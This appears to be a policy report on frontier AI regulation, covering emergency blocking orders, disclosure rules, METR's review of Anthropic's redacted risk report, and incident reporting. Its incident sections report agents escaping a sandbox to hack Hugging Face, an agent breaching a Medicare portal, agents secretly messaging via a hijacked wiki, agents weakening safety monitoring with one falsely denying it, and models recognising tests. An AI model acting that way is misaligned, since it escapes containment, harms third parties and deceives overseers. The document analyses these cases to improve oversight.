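An order could apply to all uses of a model or only to certain customers, purposes or types of access. It could also depend on safeguards, for example by suspending cyber work until the developer repairs a filter. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on the model's outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

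The process has two stages, a provisional order and then a decision. Before serving a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that there is no time. The order itself requires only a preliminary determination of danger. If the Secretary serves it on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, until 10 April, and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, 45 days after service.

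To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a full written finding. That order lasts 90 days, until 14 July, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding. The developer can apply at any point to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift it if the risk is no longer imminent, or if the developer meets the conditions for release, which the order must state.

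Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except to hear claims that the law is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would then have sole jurisdiction, and the final order would stay in force during the case unless the court ruled otherwise. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the judge would consider whether the Secretary had acted reasonably rather than whether the model was dangerous.

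The government carries the burden of proof at a hearing that the Secretary or the Secretary's appointee decides. If the case then reaches an independent judge, the developer has to show that the decision was unreasonable. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length would have ended before any court could examine it.

The developer and the public would still have been better off than in June, because the Secretary would have had to state the preliminary basis for the order, describe any fix that would end the danger, and send Congress a copy within three days. Lifting the order early would have required published reasons. The bill would also stop officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They might give another reason, but they would still be barred if that risk was a substantial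 part of their real reason.

### The blocking rule in Anthropic's draft bill

In a June statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which showed the kind of process it wanted.

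The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic, and the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

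The draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in the burden of proof. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public ($B$ in the earlier example). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking ($H$).

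*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement defending the approach by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, but thinks that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He accepts that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also says that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, but this is hard to reconcile with a ban on any other agency suspending a model.

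Mowshowitz replies that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, so it is a precedent for blocking something before hearing the arguments. He thinks frontier models need that rule because some of their harms would be irreversible. He also takes the danger of abuse seriously, and wants a formal blocking power that developers can quickly challenge in court.

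An order blocking a model could take effect at once and lapse unless a judge confirmed it within, say, ten days. That seems better than either Anthropic's draft, which would leave a dangerous model on sale during the court case, or the FRONTIER Act, which could keep a safe one off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. At the first hearing, the government would need to show only a substantial chance of serious harm, because holding back a flagged model may be well worth it even when the model is probably safe. The government should need stronger evidence to keep the model blocked for months.

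### Internal deployment

Checks before public release may come too late if the danger begins inside the company. Developers often use a new model for their own work long before selling it, sometimes with fewer safeguards and with access to valuable code and computers. Some models have got into off-limits systems during testing, which a check at public release would not have prevented.

The FRONTIER Act handles internal use better than most proposals. It defines deployment as making a model available to others, but it also requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. Large developers would send the government a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. IVOs would assess internal use at the very largest companies, and emergency orders could restrict it.

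A developer could finish a model the day after sending one quarterly summary and use it across the company for nearly three months, a long time in this industry, before mentioning it in the next. Developers in the lowest tier would send no summaries, so officials might hear nothing until a critical safety incident. In either case, an emergency power would be of little use until the Secretary learned that the model existed.

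The developer should make a separate, recorded decision before a model leaves its sealed test environment and gets access to company systems or the internet. Much of the pre-release testing won't have happened by then, but the developer can begin with narrow permissions, widen them as results come in, and tell the regulator when it does so. This would slow down some research, but much less than requiring approval before staff could use a model at all.

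### Open weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that ability. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them, but not unrelated people who had already downloaded the weights. Even if an order covered such people, it would be nearly impossible to enforce against copies all over the world.

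Suppose a dangerous model does $10 million of damage a day. If the developer hosts it and withdraws it after 30 days, the damage is $300 million. If the weights are public and people misuse them for three years, it is about $11 billion. Blocking a safe model cost $200 million in the earlier example, so releasing a dangerous one costs 1.5 times as much if it is hosted and 55 times as much if it is open. The threshold for blocking a flagged model was a ratio of 2.1, so the same test result could justify releasing the hosted version under close watch and blocking the open one.

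Blocking open weights also has a larger downside than assumed above, because their benefits last too. Researchers can study the model freely, and customers don't depend on the developer or its government. After the June restriction, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Nobody can cut off a hospital's access to a model that runs on its own machines. Blocking a release also protects hardly anyone if equally capable weights are already public.

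The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment and public report. But the developer could publish the report together with the weights, too late for anyone to act on it. The report should come out at least several weeks before the weights, and it should describe what the model can do after skilled testers have trained away its refusals. A developer can also host the model for a few months before releasing the weights. If serious misuse appears in that time, the developer can still keep them private.

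## Deciding what developers must publish

A report published several weeks before a model's weights is useful only if its readers can act on it, and what they can do depends on who they are. Customers, journalists, investors and the developer's own staff can compare a company's promises with its actions and take their money or labour elsewhere, but they can't check most of the numbers. A regulator can read trade secrets, compare companies' private figures and order changes, but it has few experts, and officials may withhold a finding that embarrasses the government. Outside researchers are the most likely to notice a flaw in a test, but they need the method and ideally the data to do so.

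Suppose a developer measures how much its model helps novices with laboratory biology. The public needs the result and the level at which the developer promised to stop. Researchers also need to know how many novices took part and what other tools they had. Only the regulator should see the tasks, because they could help someone plan an attack.

### Disclosure duties in California, New York and Europe

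California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they find, measure and limit severe risks. Every frontier developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses. In that report, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's requirements for both documents, and also requires developers to file ownership information with the state's new oversight office.

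Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore know far more about a model than customers do.

| Document | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (still a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it | AI Office receives it; public summary where needed | Large developers publish it |
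| Report with each new model | All frontier developers publish it; large ones add risk assessments | AI Office receives it; public summary where needed | All frontier developers publish it, with any risk assessments |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | Large developers publish a summary and a redacted copy |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary every three months | No separate report | Large developers send the government a summary every three months |
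| Unredacted version | Developer keeps it for five years | AI Office can read it | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receives it |

All these systems also have a separate, confidential channel for reporting incidents.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Much of the House bill repeats California law, so the audit would be the largest gain for the public. The auditor would have to state whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, describe each material deviation and the developer's reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

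The duty to report on new models has a gap for small developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but only large developers would need a framework. A small laboratory with a very capable model could leave that part of its report almost empty and still comply. A developer could also postpone publishing the report if it released a model confidentially for security reasons, provided the Under Secretary got a copy at the time. That seems sensible for a model that goes first to a few companies defending their networks.

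The bill sets a looser redaction rule for developers' own reports than for reports by IVOs, the licensed assessors of the largest developers. In its own reports, a developer could remove material to protect trade secrets, its safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would have to describe and justify each cut and send the Under Secretary the full text. In IVO reports, a company could cut only what is reasonably necessary, and would have to account for omitted material as well as redactions. The Under Secretary would also rule within 30 days on any complaint from federal or participating state officials that a cut was too broad. The bill does not explain why the looser rule applies to the reports developers write about themselves, where they have the most to gain from cutting too much.

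### Late, missing and disputed reports

When publication was voluntary, companies often published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. Under the FRONTIER Act, a three-week delay could cost up to $21 million, at $1 million a day, which is less than Google's parent company takes in each hour.

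The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. The researchers had changed the questions by then, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. But companies earn points even for disclosures that have no bearing on catastrophic risk, and IBM's models are well behind the frontier.

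In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber capability, and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The group could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework, but outsiders couldn't settle the dispute because they couldn't see how staff had understood the rule, which an auditor with access to internal records could have checked.

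California won't publish its first official reports under SB 53 until 2027, and those will cover incidents and whistleblowers, not whether companies followed their frameworks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Readers can rarely compare the public version of a company's risk report with the private one. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw both versions of a report that Anthropic issued in August 2026, and the two gave different impressions.

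In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

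*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, a member of the public would have concluded that Anthropic was below this threshold, while a reader of the private version would have thought it could be on either side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

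METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, including scores for unreleased models, and on training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. They did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

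Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

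That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, so the published benchmarks don't establish a doubling, and METR's confidence depends heavily on evidence it couldn't show.

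Including unreleased models also changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the system card for a recent Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, implied a figure of about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. With only the public models, a reader could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

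### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as the biggest of these, but the company's staff had no agreed view.

In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji to report that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra shows how the reported speedup could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast, although the two figures seem to conflict. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

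Suppose that half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. In a simple economic model, the rate at which algorithms improve is

$$A \propto \sqrt{L \times K}$$

where $L$ is researchers' labour and $K$ is the computing power for experiments. With $K$ unchanged, tripling $A$ takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises her estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

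This is close to the staff's answer, though an emoji poll and an assumed square root are a weak basis for precise agreement. An outsider can do little more with the published figures, which are enough to test whether METR's account is consistent but not whether it is true.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's redactions included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

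Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, so its restraint on the subject is weak evidence that the redactions were justified.

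Marked redactions at least show readers that something is missing, but a rule requiring companies to justify them doesn't cover evidence that a company summarises or never mentions. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, yet it relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR's own cross-company risk report earlier this year had a similar weakness, because METR flagged companies' redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

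The FRONTIER Act would have fixed only part of this. Anthropic could still have called the evidence a trade secret, so the public might have seen no more than it did. The bill's ban on false impressions covers reports that accompany a model's release, so it might not apply to a periodic report like the one in August. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk more generally, but neither it nor the bill treats faster AI research as a catastrophic risk in itself. The plainest public statement came in a securities filing. Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to tell investors that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

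A better rule would let a company withhold evidence but not change the conclusion. The public version would have to give the same central estimate and range as the confidential one, and state how likely the company thinks it is to have crossed its own threshold. In August, Anthropic could have published "just under two, and possibly more" without revealing anything about how it trains models.

### How to read a system card

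A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some cards run to hundreds of pages, so it helps to start from the claim that supports the release and ask a few questions about it:

1. Which version of the model, with which safeguards, produced the result?
2. Did the company set the threshold before it saw the score?
3. How many trials or people does the figure come from, and what exactly did the testers ask?
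4. Would more computing, better tools or further training have raised the score?
5. Could the model tell that it was in a test?
6. Which outsiders checked the claim, and could the company cut what they wrote?
7. What evidence does the conclusion need that the card leaves out?
8. Has a test from the previous card disappeared?

The third question is especially useful for staff surveys. When Anthropic reported that employees felt about four times more productive with Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering. It also suggested that Anthropic say so if the survey was low-effort. METR (2026) found a more serious problem in Anthropic's February report, where the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" in an already small survey. METR thought the evidence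 inadequate. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

In the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But Sol ran without its production safeguards, so a reader should first check that Astra did too. The reader should then check the number of trials, because if there were only 100, Astra's true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

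Apollo Research also found that Astra often recognises tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised this one. But in simulations, Britain's AI Security Institute saw more unauthorised supply-chain attacks from Astra than from earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol deserves some weight, because companies have little reason to exaggerate bad news about their own products. Together, these results support the claim that Astra did better on one test, but they don't show that it stays within its limits when it works for customers.

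### Vague promises, secrets and attackers

The best argument for disclosure is that it lets legislators write rules for problems that actually exist. METR's work is a good example, even in redacted form. The acceleration is clearest when the data include models that Anthropic hadn't released, which nobody could have learned from system cards. This is a strong reason to require reports on internal models as well as those on sale. Amodei now argues that transparency is no longer enough, but a regulator that goes further will still need this information to decide where to set limits.

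One objection to disclosure laws is that they reward vague promises. A developer that writes "we will take appropriate measures if capabilities become concerning" can hardly break its word, unlike one that writes "we will not release a model that solves 65% of these tasks." If the law punishes only broken promises, careful lawyers will make sure the framework contains few specific ones. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by making the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Those requirements should include thresholds specific enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one.

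The objection about secrets is more serious, because if Anthropic's methods would speed up its competitors, publishing them could intensify the race that makes frontier AI dangerous. But a company could use that argument to withhold almost any evidence of rapid progress, and at present the company itself decides what to withhold. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, backs a call for Congress to subpoena the full evidence. Giving the regulator a standing right to read such evidence would be less dramatic and would cover every developer. The public version could follow after a year, when competitors would probably have found many of the same methods.

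Details of safeguards can also help attackers, but delaying publication usually solves this. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported on their three-week search for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They described the system as it was up to 21 July, three months earlier. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its live systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR hadn't verified the repairs. Someone outside the company should verify repairs before the details are published.

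## Detecting and reporting failures after release

Pre-release tests and forecasts miss some flaws that appear only when people use a model, and developers can't fix flaws that nobody has noticed. Frontier models therefore need monitoring while in use, as medicines do. This monitoring must also cover models used inside the developer's own company, where two of the best-documented failures of 2026 began.

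### Where warnings come from

The developer can see more than anyone else because it can search the records of everything its models do. But its monitoring may be weakest where the models are least restrained. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that the safeguards on its products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the agents were running in an internal test with some safeguards switched off.

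Users notice bad answers but rarely see what an agent does on other people's computers. Outside researchers are good at finding jailbreaks. Victims know that someone has broken into their systems but may not know that a model did it. Staff may know about an alert that a manager ignored.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to look beyond their own records by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all let members of the public report incidents to the government. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, which is unfortunate because a victim may be the first to know about an incident.

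### What counts as a critical safety incident

The American texts list the same four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

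The definitions differ in how much harm they require. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) counts stolen weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. So does the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act. If a foreign government copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it to either state under those headings until someone was injured or killed. The FRONTIER Act does not have this condition.

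In the EU AI Act, "serious incident" covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, have a separate duty to report. One failure could therefore require reports from two companies.

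| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (still a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Loss of control | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Only if it causes a listed harm or breach | Yes |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 72 hours |
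| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning of the model's involvement | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

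The shortest EU deadline is two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The American texts let a developer amend its first report but set no timetable for doing so.

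When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose that on 1 March a developer has good reason to suspect an incident, and it confirms the incident on 20 March. The FRONTIER Act would require a report by 4 March. Under SB 53, the developer could wait until 4 April by arguing that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

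| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use an internal software system to message one another, which OpenAI had not expected |
| Early July | Agents compromise the same system and cause an outage |
| July | Agents get out of the sandbox, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
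| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR publishes its own investigation |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) confirms that Hugging Face, the victim, reported the breach first. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. More monitoring would not have helped much where staff had already seen the signs.

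METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records days after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed hacking incidents during its evaluations. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to check its own records, and prompting such checks is among the best reasons for requiring disclosure.

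### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
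| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
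| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public |

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and took both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Hollingworth (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

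OpenAI's email came 83 days after the break-in. The company took up to 54 days to record the breach, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have removed most of the delay after the breach was recorded, but it would not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner. OpenAI found it only through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a reporting law also needs to require developers to look for breaches. The Australian government then took nine days to get the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, a delay that no rule for developers would have prevented.

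### Whether the rules required a report

Outsiders don't know exactly when OpenAI had enough information to start each clock. It must have had enough by 21 July for Hugging Face and by 12 August for Medicare, so these are the latest possible deadlines:

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable; 5 August if due | Probably no report due |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Arguable; 24 July if due | Probably no report due |
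| EU Code | Probably due; 26 July | Doubtful; 17 August if due |
| FRONTIER Act, had it been law | Probably due; 24 July | Arguable; 15 August if due |

Neither case is known to have killed or injured anyone, so neither would count as a loss-of-control incident under SB 53. The Hugging Face case might still qualify as deception, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's controls in a test meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the Medicare case, the agent attacked someone else's system, and no published account describes it deceiving OpenAI.

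The answers would be the same under New York's definition, but the law's duties have not yet taken effect. The governor signed the final text only in March, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

In Europe, the break-in at Hugging Face fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The duty to report it may not apply, though, mainly because the Act covers models on the EU market and the research model that did much of the hacking was internal. The case for reporting GPT-5.6 Sol's part is stronger because that model had gone on sale on 9 July. The Medicare agent was also internal, and that breach may not have been serious enough to report.

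The FRONTIER Act would count loss of control even when no one is injured, but it doesn't define the term. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. That would include the Hugging Face case. It's less clear that OpenAI lost control of an agent that went too far in carrying out a research task.

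OpenAI publicly disclosed its role at Hugging Face, but outsiders can't find out whether it also filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public-records law. It did file one with the European Commission about a third episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring and that a Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its deadline.

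In the Medicare case, OpenAI was late to tell the victim, though none of these rules clearly required it to do so at all. Under the rules, reports go to regulators in Sacramento, New York, Brussels or Washington, so an Australian agency would hear only if one of those regulators passed the news on. Developers should have to notify the owner of any system their model enters within the same 72 hours, and to use a named government contact rather than a public inbox.

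### Near misses, tests and internal use

The early-July outage was a near miss. If it counted as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report it within three days of recognising what had happened. Officials might not have acted on the report, but someone senior at OpenAI would probably have had to read it and decide whether the tests should continue.

A better definition of a reportable incident would cover any case in which a model leaves an environment meant to contain it or enters a system without the system owner's permission, whether in a product, a test or internal work. Both 2026 cases would then qualify without any argument about deception or control. The exemption for deception in tests is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but it should end when the behaviour affects someone outside the test. Evaluators should also have to report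 such incidents, because models have acted against outsiders in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute too. The American texts require only developers to report.

OpenAI has gone further than the law clearly requires by publishing a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the list had reached 19 by 16 October and that most cases dated from May or June. Four days later, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

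The list is useful to researchers but doesn't give a failure rate. If all 19 cases came from a search of 2 billion runs that missed nothing, the rate would be about 1 in 100 million. But the search probably missed some cases, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. If such a list is required, the developer should also have to report how many runs it searched, what it searched for and how many cases it left out.

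### Who investigates

OpenAI investigated its own agents, and METR could examine them only with the company's cooperation. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. The NTSB can subpoena evidence but can't fine anyone. It lets the manufacturer's engineers, but not its lawyers, help investigate, and it writes the conclusions itself. Because it is separate from the regulator, it can also report the regulator's mistakes.

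NASA runs a confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes names before sharing what it learns.

*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a reporting desk with "no detectives". Developers would have to report only an incident's date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else officials require by regulation. Officials would have no general power to subpoena information about incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives text would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment of a very large developer after an incident, but the same firm that approved the developer's precautions could carry it out. Smaller developers would not face these assessments.

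The European AI Office can conduct its own investigations and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit has 36 people. Because the Office both investigates a company and decides whether to punish it, the company's staff have a reason to say as little as possible.

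Congress could pass a statute creating a small investigation board with subpoena power but no power to punish. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 under an executive order and modeled on the NTSB, had no subpoena power. It produced a respected report on an intrusion at Microsoft, but the government dissolved the board in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of American telecom networks.

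### Protecting staff who speak up

Investigators often depend on insiders to tell them where to look. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

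The law protects disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI suggests it should.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they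 feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Companies need to protect secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them. But even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53's special protection might not cover what he told METR, though other California employment law might help. A rule that gives evaluators access to staff should also protect those staff when they answer questions and specify in advance what they may share.

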